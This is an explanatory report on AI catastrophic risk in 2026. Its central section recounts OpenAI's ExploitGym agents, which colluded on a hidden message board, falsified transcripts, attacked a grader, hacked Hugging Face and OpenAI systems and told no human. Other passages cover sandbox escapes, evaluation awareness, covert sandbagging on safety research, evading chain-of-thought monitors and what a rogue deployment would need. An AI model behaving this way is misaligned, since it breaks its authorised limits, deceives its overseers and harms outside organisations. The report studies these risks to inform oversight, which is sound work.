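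Counting warnings can also mislead, because the people who give them are far from independent. The July letter had more than 1,300 signers, but they have colleagues, training and reading in common, and some may be repeating what others told them. With the first set of numbers, each warning multiplies the odds of serious danger by 1.5, so ten warnings would raise the probability from 5% to about 75% if they were independent. A count also has to include developers who do not warn. On the same numbers, a developer's silence divides the odds by four, which more than cancels three warnings. The real effect of silence is probably smaller, because a company may keep quiet for commercial reasons.

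Someone with a starting estimate of 5% can also count the same warnings twice. Prominent people have been warning about AI for more than a decade, and if the 5% already reflects those warnings, it should not rise each time an executive repeats them. New information, such as a report of an incident or a statement that a method which used to work is failing, deserves more weight. Pachocki's warning about chain-of-thought monitoring is an example. He described the decline of a method his own company relies on, and outside researchers can test the claim.

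### The stated probabilities

Several people have estimated the probability of disaster from AI, but they meant different things by disaster. Accounts differ even on what Amodei's estimate covers. The Washington Times reports that he gave a 25% chance of catastrophic consequences, including loss of human control, dangerous misuse and severe job disruption. Nolan reports his estimate as a 10% to 25% chance that AI will destroy humanity. Humanity would survive mass unemployment, so someone could accept 25% for the first description and a far lower number for the second.

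The best-known survey of AI researchers includes views from outside the leading companies. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published in top AI conferences and journals.

| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | Human extinction | Ten years |
| Paul Christiano (September 2026) | 15% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Three years |
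| Daniel Kokotajlo (2024) | 70% | AI destroys humanity or does it catastrophic harm | Not stated |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 100 years in one version, not stated in the others |

Hubinger's figure is the most alarming for the period it covers, apart from Christiano's, because it counts only extinction within ten years. Amodei's 25% looks higher but could be consistent with a much lower chance of extinction by 2036.

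The survey is evidence against the charge that only people with something to sell are worried. Many respondents were academics with no stake in a leading AI company, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. They also lacked the companies' private information, so their answers show that people can be seriously concerned without it. But they answered before the models and incidents of 2026, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to respond.

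Their answers to another pair of questions show how much such numbers depend on a question's wording. The researchers as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are nearly 70 years apart.

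Forecasters usually earn trust by making many predictions that others can check. A meteorologist who forecasts a 10% chance of rain is reliable if it rains on about one in ten of those days. Nobody can build up such a record on human extinction. Even if humanity survived Hubinger's ten years, we would learn little about the true risk, because survival would be 90% likely if that risk were 10% and 99.9% likely if it were a hundred times smaller.

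The probabilities also depend on what people do after hearing them. If Amodei's warning led governments to adopt effective rules, the risk would fall, and the lack of a catastrophe would not show that he was wrong. He has not said how far he assumed the world would take his advice when he estimated 25%.

These figures are therefore a poor basis for precise calculation, and the gap between 10% and 25% is not a finding. They are still evidence that some well-informed people consider the danger large and disagree widely about its size. A rough figure is enough for many decisions. If a policy would be justified even at a 1% risk, the case for it does not depend on whether Hubinger or Amodei is closer to the truth.

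### What the companies have done

If developers believe their warnings, it should show in decisions that go against their own interests. Anthropic weakened its record on this in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy, and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause under certain conditions. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* sets out the reasoning that a company pausing alone would fall behind other developers and do little to reduce the overall risk. It also describes a cycle that can follow, in which looser commitments speed up development and the extra speed creates pressure to loosen them further.

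Dropping the pledge is consistent with believing the warnings. Someone who thinks a lone pause is useless can reasonably abandon a pledge to pause and ask for rules that bind everyone, as Amodei did later in the year. But dropping the pledge makes Anthropic's other promises less reassuring, because the company made it when a pause looked distant and withdrew it as its models became more dangerous and the pledge might have started to matter.

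The Future of Life Institute found in July that the largest AI companies, not only Anthropic, had weakened key safety commitments as their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so the companies could call it biased against them, but it still ranked Anthropic first, with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

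ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) points out that in September both Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within about a week of calling for a slower pace. The releases conflict with those calls less than they seem to, because developers finish most of the work on a model well before its release, and Amodei had asked for slower improvement in future, which does not require a company to shelve a finished product. But each release also pushes rivals to respond, and a company that wanted to set an example could have waited.

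Both chief executives replied to such doubts at the UN Security Council. Altman denied that OpenAI was locked in a race it could not leave, and said it had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. Amodei said Anthropic believed it had the industry's best record of preventing these risks, and promised to slow down as much as necessary to ensure each release was safe. His promise sounds much like the kind of unilateral commitment Anthropic had dropped in February, and he gave no test for when it would apply.

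Altman could point to a real example. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Days after Altman's speech, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, and hours later it paused training again. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

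The pauses are better evidence than the essays, because they gave rivals time to catch up. They also show that a leading developer can pause without waiting for everyone else, which weakens the case for Anthropic's February decision. But both pauses followed embarrassing incidents, when OpenAI needed to show that it was responding, and it decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough.

A week after the second pause, David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI in an essay for *The Atlantic*. He had worked at the company for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote in the essay that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care. He told Simon (2026),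 in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's "culture is broken".

Robinson mainly criticizes OpenAI's reliance on trial and error, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. In a passage reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, but this does not quite answer the criticism, because improving after each failure is the method Robinson objects to. His testimony is unusually useful because he was describing work he had done himself and did not have to predict how a superintelligent system would behave.

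*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, says that the company warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and "is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, added in its announcement that Anthropic was presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week.

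Some of the signers have competing interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which promotes open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. The signers also disagree about the danger. Nate Soares expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, while Gary Marcus considers extinction unlikely. Their agreement is some evidence about whether Anthropic's behaviour matches its reputation, but very weak evidence about how dangerous AI is. A company can be reckless with a technology and still describe its dangers accurately.

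## What incidents and tests show about loss of control

Readers who distrust the developers' warnings can look at how their models have behaved. The best-documented case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and METR each published an account on 26 August. Two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had transcripts from about 1,300 agents, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Their account of the agents' beliefs and goals is based on that reasoning, which may omit some of what drove the agents' behaviour.

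### A hacking test that spread to real companies

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into computers. In each task, an agent gets software with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. Beginning on 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

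Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents with impossible tasks had no legitimate way to succeed, and some had enough computing time to keep trying for days.

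OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other. But the agents all used the same software service, and on 8 July one that was stuck left a message there asking for help. Others found the message and answered. About 1,200 agents eventually joined this message board, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have had full marks at once, and nothing they did afterwards improved their scores.

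The agents then looked for ways to make the cheating appear legitimate. Some tried to swap the program they were supposed to attack for an easier one, while others tried to interfere with the grader or falsify their own transcripts. METR found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, though all were small and obvious trials. One agent became an organiser and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably end their chance of passing. One volunteer with plenty of computing time left hesitated, then wrote "Sacrifice rational" and agreed.

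On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The next day agents got into the company's servers. Hundreds dropped other projects to join the attack, and about 700 took part. METR had an AI model classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and it classified 97 as hoping to learn about the grader or gain access to it.

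OpenAI found that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code and a limited amount of other private data. They also used computers rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and a user's account on another service. Meanwhile, agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a cluster of research computers. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The damage was tiny compared with a catastrophe, but the agents caused it while pursuing a test result they could have obtained without doing any of this.

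### The limits the agents kept

The agents had not misunderstood their instructions. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task, and one agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server.

Some agents held back. One asked the message board for permission to email a real researcher and request access to a dataset. Another vetoed the plan because it would amount to manipulating a person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the plan was also the one that found the Hugging Face credentials. Another agent had a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It did neither, citing "huge ethical risks", but went on using its illegitimate access. A few agents refused to join the attack.

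Such restraint was rare. More often, an agent noted that the attack was out of bounds but carried on because its task was impossible and other agents were already taking part. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation.

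No agent told a human. METR searched the transcripts and found three to six agents that considered it but none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents sometimes asked one another what was allowed. More than 90% of the agents that METR counted as active on the board at the time joined the attack, which supports Amodei's doubt that AI systems would keep each other in check.

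METR found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people at OpenAI. They mostly tried to fool the grader and get past automated security checks. That is somewhat reassuring, because an agent that hides its intentions from its developer is much harder to stop. But some agents put misleading descriptions on malicious files they sent to Hugging Face, so they could deceive when it helped them.

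### The safeguards people had switched off

OpenAI had deliberately removed several protections. The agents ran without the filters that protect its public products, because a test that blocks hacking would understate how well a model can hack. They also ran without the usual standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions. OpenAI later found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

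OpenAI had not applied chain-of-thought monitoring to these tests either. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation using what it learned about the attack, so this estimate may overstate how well the monitors would have caught an unfamiliar one.

People also missed several warnings. Agents had been leaving each other notes since 12 May. Later that month an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents had set up a message board, but the staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity overwhelmed the shared software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also wiped the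 board, and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders handling the response had not understood what the agents' messages meant.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its data was safe. OpenAI did not discover that its agents were involved until 20 July, a week after the agents had lost access.

Better precautions would probably have prevented these incidents. But companies train and test their most capable models before anyone else sees them, and during that work they have a reason to remove protections. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training by reinforcement learning and all testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is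 false.

The independent investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, could remove confidential information from the report, and did not let the investigators run the main model involved. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They found that its analysis often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that this method would fail completely if the models really were conspiring. METR says OpenAI was forthcoming and removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But their agreement excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, which is the question that matters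 most for catastrophic risk.

### Incidents at other companies

Other developers' models had also attacked real organisations, as Anthropic's prospectus acknowledged. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had got onto the internet during hacking tests and entered the systems of three organisations. The tests used a fictional scenario in which a flag was hidden on another machine, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Two of the organisations told Anthropic that they had not noticed anything.

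Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access to a configuration mistake in an outside company's test environment. This makes the incidents weaker evidence of misalignment than the attack on Hugging Face. The models did not have to break through a barrier to reach the internet, and a model in a fictional exercise might mistake a real computer for part of the exercise. The incidents are better evidence about containment, because a single wrong setting exposed outsiders to a model that Anthropic was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

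Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. Its model Muse Spark 1.1 breached another company and altered its internal systems, according to reporting summarised in Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*. Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular, the testing company that had also helped Anthropic review its incidents. Irregular said it was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed and involved neither an escape from a sandbox nor a sophisticated attack. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such mistakes "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

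The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, again without cyber safeguards. The model took a series of unauthorised actions, which a configuration mistake does not explain. Channelwise's *Another day, another rogue AI attack* (2026) reports that the institute described sustained action directed at real people and organisations.

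The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented dozens of smaller incidents across the major companies. Together, these cases make it difficult to treat the Hugging Face attack as a peculiarity of one model. They do not show how common such behaviour is, because companies have published the failures they found but not how often their agents had the same opportunity and did not take it.

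### What tests of newer models found

Tests can supply those missing rates, because researchers can put a model in the same situation many times. Some recent results are encouraging. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios and Mythos 5 in 39%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra, the next major model, never did.

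These improvements suggest that more capable models need not behave worse. They also support Amodei's view that developers can reduce the danger with careful work, at least when they know which behaviour to look for.

A low rate can still be a problem when a company runs many agents. If each of 100 agents had an independent 3.1% chance of breaking out of a sandbox, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one would break out. The message board that led to the Hugging Face attack began with a single agent's request for help. Even if a model passes 300 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, about 200 of 20,000 agents would fail.

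Test results are also less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The newsletter Transformer reports that Astra also mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, thought this undermined its tests of Astra. The UK AI Security Institute has found that newer models often recognise that they may be in a test. This awareness does not prove that a model is only pretending to behave well.

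OpenAI found a different problem with Astra in November. Staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when they asked it to help with some safety research. For *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), the company gave Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items in the capabilities version and about 10% in the safety version, and it did not disclose that it was doing worse work. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

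The drop coincided with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning, so the motive may not have been sinister. Some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would worry many people, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. But a researcher cannot correct a refusal that looks like an honest failure, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. It also became more common during reinforcement learning, for reasons the company could not identify. This is a problem for the plan to have AI do much of the alignment research, because a model that does poor work without saying so could make a useful safety method look useless.

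Astra therefore stayed within its authorised target better than its predecessor did, but it was less honest about its effort. A single score for "alignment" would hide that difference. Developers can train and test against the last failure they found, but they may discover a new one only by chance.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark and colleagues investigated how training might produce such failures. It is normally hard to tell whether a model is trying to help its user or please its grader, because both aims lead to the same answer. They separated the two by teaching models that the grader rewarded one thing and that users or developers wanted another. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. The later versions more often did what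 the grader rewarded.

That result fits the Hugging Face attack, in which agents put enormous effort into satisfying a grader that did not exist. However, the result comes from only one model, and developers do give their released models safety training. The study shows that reinforcement learning can push a model towards seeking reward, but not how strongly it does so in the models people use.

### Whether monitors would catch it

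If tests miss a dangerous tendency, a developer has to notice it while the model is working. Monitoring would probably have stopped the July attack, but it is becoming less dependable. OpenAI found that Astra could evade its chain-of-thought monitors when told to, mainly on tasks that required less reasoning. The company had no evidence that the model was hiding messages inside ordinary text. Most of its findings came from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra can do this, but not that it would do so unprompted.

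The UK AI Security Institute has also found newer models harder to monitor. Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that this kind of monitoring currently has no good substitute.

In August, Anthropic published a risk report concluding that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR assessed the evidence for this in October, and its best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was that Anthropic was right. METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

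METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists lapses that Anthropic itself disclosed. For example, the company let the grading process see a good deal of the models' reasoning, which could teach them to conceal it, and in one instance agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

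The two parts of METR's verdict are consistent. A home inspector might judge that a house is unlikely to burn down this month because its electricity isn't connected, and still find its smoke alarms inadequate. The risk of fire would rise once the power was on.

### What a takeover would still require

To escape their developer permanently, agents would have to do much more than break into a company. They would need to copy the model's weights to other computers, find enough computing power to run them, and keep that power after people started looking for them. The July agents relied on OpenAI's computers throughout. Early on 12 July, many of their runs stopped at the same time, for reasons METR could not determine. All eleven of the attack's main coordinators were gone by then or soon after, and the attack quickly subsided.

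METR had examined this kind of danger before the incident in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report assessed the risk of "rogue deployments", in which agents operate without their developer's knowledge or permission, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, it concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them robust against a serious effort to shut them down. The assessment is now nine months old and covers none of the models released since.

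A takeover would also require goals that last longer than a single task. The July transcripts contain evidence for both sides of the dispute over whether AI will seek power. Of the 100 agents whose motives METR classified, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Passing a hacking test is a narrow goal, yet it led many agents to acquire access that might be useful later, much as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. The thesis also predicts that agents will try to preserve themselves, but some of these agents gave up their own runs to help others. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents wanted control over people.

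Because the agents were willing to help each other, their work depended less on any one of them surviving. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to another with more computing time, which carried on the work. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software service. A project can therefore continue after the agents that began it are gone, even if none of them has a long-term plan.

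AI could cause serious harm without taking over permanently. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from a foothold on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of the company's computers. If more capable agents could do the same to a power company or a payment network, they might cause great damage before anyone shut them down. The incidents are much stronger evidence for this kind of temporary loss of control than for extinction.

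Nobody has observed an AI system that could withstand a determined human response, and no test has measured how far away such a system is. The incidents and tests therefore cannot support either a figure such as Hubinger's 10% or one close to zero. METR judged the present risk low because models were not yet capable enough, and the developers are working to make them more capable.

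## What is known about biological and cyber misuse

A person can use an AI model to help cause a disaster even if the model never escapes or disobeys anyone. Developers fear this because AI may give many people abilities that only a few experts used to have. Suppose 1,000 people know how to make a pathogen that could start a pandemic, and one person in 100,000 would want to make one. The expected number of people with both the knowledge and the wish would be 0.01. If AI spread the knowledge to ten million people, that number would rise to 100.

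The numbers are invented, and the first result is probably too high, because people who know how to cause this kind of harm rarely want to. Someone who has spent ten years learning to handle pathogens has a career to lose and colleagues who might notice misuse. AI might give that knowledge to people without those restraints, but it is not clear that it can, and the evidence is much weaker for biology than for computer hacking.

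### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Doctors may already have a vaccine or treatment for a known disease, but they would have to start from nothing against a new one.

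In its September *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not the higher CB-2. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

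Anthropic has found these judgments harder to make as its models have improved. In June, it called its verdict on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than earlier ones, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By then the company had already reworded the CB-2 threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to cover models that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but Mythos 5, as the company described it in June, might have met the old description. A model below CB-2 can therefore still be very useful to a capable team.

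The verdicts also depend heavily on human testers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic relied mostly on sessions in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. The testers found its strategic judgment, ideas and technical guidance lacking. More skilful testers might have got more dangerous help from it, and outsiders cannot repeat the sessions.

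Once a model has reached CB-1, safety depends on restricting what users can get from it. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. In its August risk report, the company disclosed a gap in a classifier that it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Because of the gap, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from known weapons, but still rated it no higher than "low". The company also cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It still barred work in fields such as virology that could serve either medicine or weapons.

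Beneficial research can be hard to distinguish from misuse, as one blocked request shows. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that a user asked Claude to help write a grant application for research on making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic said that such research could "certainly" lead to better vaccines, but could also make the virus more dangerous. The request alone does not show which the user wanted.

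### What happened when beginners tried

The best public evidence about beginners comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without safety classifiers. The tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease, and nobody taught the participants how to do them.

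Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

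The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but it does not rule out that they helped. A real attacker would also face obstacles that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate steps into one project.

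The trial shows much less about experts. Models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a beginner may not recognise such mistakes or know what to ask next. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. An experienced biologist already has those skills and would use AI for other things, such as new ideas or help with an experiment that keeps failing. The trial is therefore mainly evidence about CB-1, because CB-2 concerns people who know far more than its participants did.

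The trial also cannot show what later models can do, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. Consistent with the trial's results, Anthropic says its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help even a sophisticated user with dangerous research. But Ortutay quotes the company as saying of today's models that "we cannot make that same assurance". Governments would learn much more from a repeat of the trial with current models, and with trained biologists as well as beginners, although publishing an alarming result might encourage attackers.

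### How attackers already use AI

The evidence that AI helps attackers is much stronger for hacking, which does not require a laboratory, than for biological misuse. In the suspected Chinese campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, AI carried out attacks autonomously rather than just giving advice. Ten months later, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that every class of attacker Anthropic had investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals, now worked this way. Anyone can download software that reproduces much of the method. In most of the operations Anthropic describes, people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, and AI did much of the work in between.

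One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Whenever a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. Defenders used to slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, because attackers needed time to make new ones. Anthropic thinks AI is shifting the extra work back to the defenders.

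Criminals have become faster too. In one case, they used a single stolen credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that the most dangerous users now stood out by how well they organised AI to carry out an attack rather than by their technical skill.

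These cases show what some attackers can do, but not how common such attacks are. Anthropic chose the most notable ones, and it cannot see most of what people do with other companies' models. It also had no comparison group like the trial's internet-only group, so its estimates of how much AI helped are judgments. None of the attackers used the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Safeguards may have prevented them from doing so, or weaker models may have been good enough.

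OpenAI has also set a threshold for hacking ability. In September it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would get access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Cryptography keeps messages private and lets a computer check that a payment or a software update is genuine. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. Neither attack affected any system in use. One significantly weakened a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked on a deliberately weakened version of a widely used cipher.

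The weaknesses announced on 5 December are more serious because they are in cryptography that now protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks by quantum computers. The companies told the US government promptly and are keeping their methods secret.

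OpenAI and Anthropic say there is no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026) takes this as a strong sign that cryptography is not about to collapse, in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). On 2 December, however, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards.

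These positions are compatible. An attacker would first have to rediscover the methods, which may take a long time, but replacing cryptography is also slow. An attacker can also copy encrypted messages today and read them after learning how, so replacing the cryptography later will not protect messages that have already been copied.

Outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the flaws are. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explained in July that a complete attack is easy to verify, since researchers can share the code for anyone to run. While the methods are secret, the public must rely on the companies and the agencies they have briefed. The discovery also shows that tests of released models reveal little about unreleased ones. In September, Anthropic saw "no indication" that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities.

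### Who gains first

Software defenders have some natural advantages over attackers who have the same models. A company can search its own code for flaws before selling it, and one fix protects every customer who installs it. Developers can add to these advantages by giving defenders a new model first, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), argued in July that this "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at breaking codes. Organisations are already replacing older cryptography, so researchers can discard weak candidate replacements before many people depend on them.

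But a fix protects only those who install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. Defenders therefore need a head start longer than the time they take to install the fix. Anthropic and OpenAI are bringing forward their own switch to the newer standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. If another laboratory rediscovered the weaknesses in a year, both companies would be ready, but an organisation that needed three years to switch would be exposed for two years.

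Many organisations seem to have little time to strengthen their cyber defences. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter of a "limited window" to do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They also wrote that AI is already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Some of the signers sell AI or security products and would profit if others took their advice. But a government statement in June gave a similar timeline of "months", not years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

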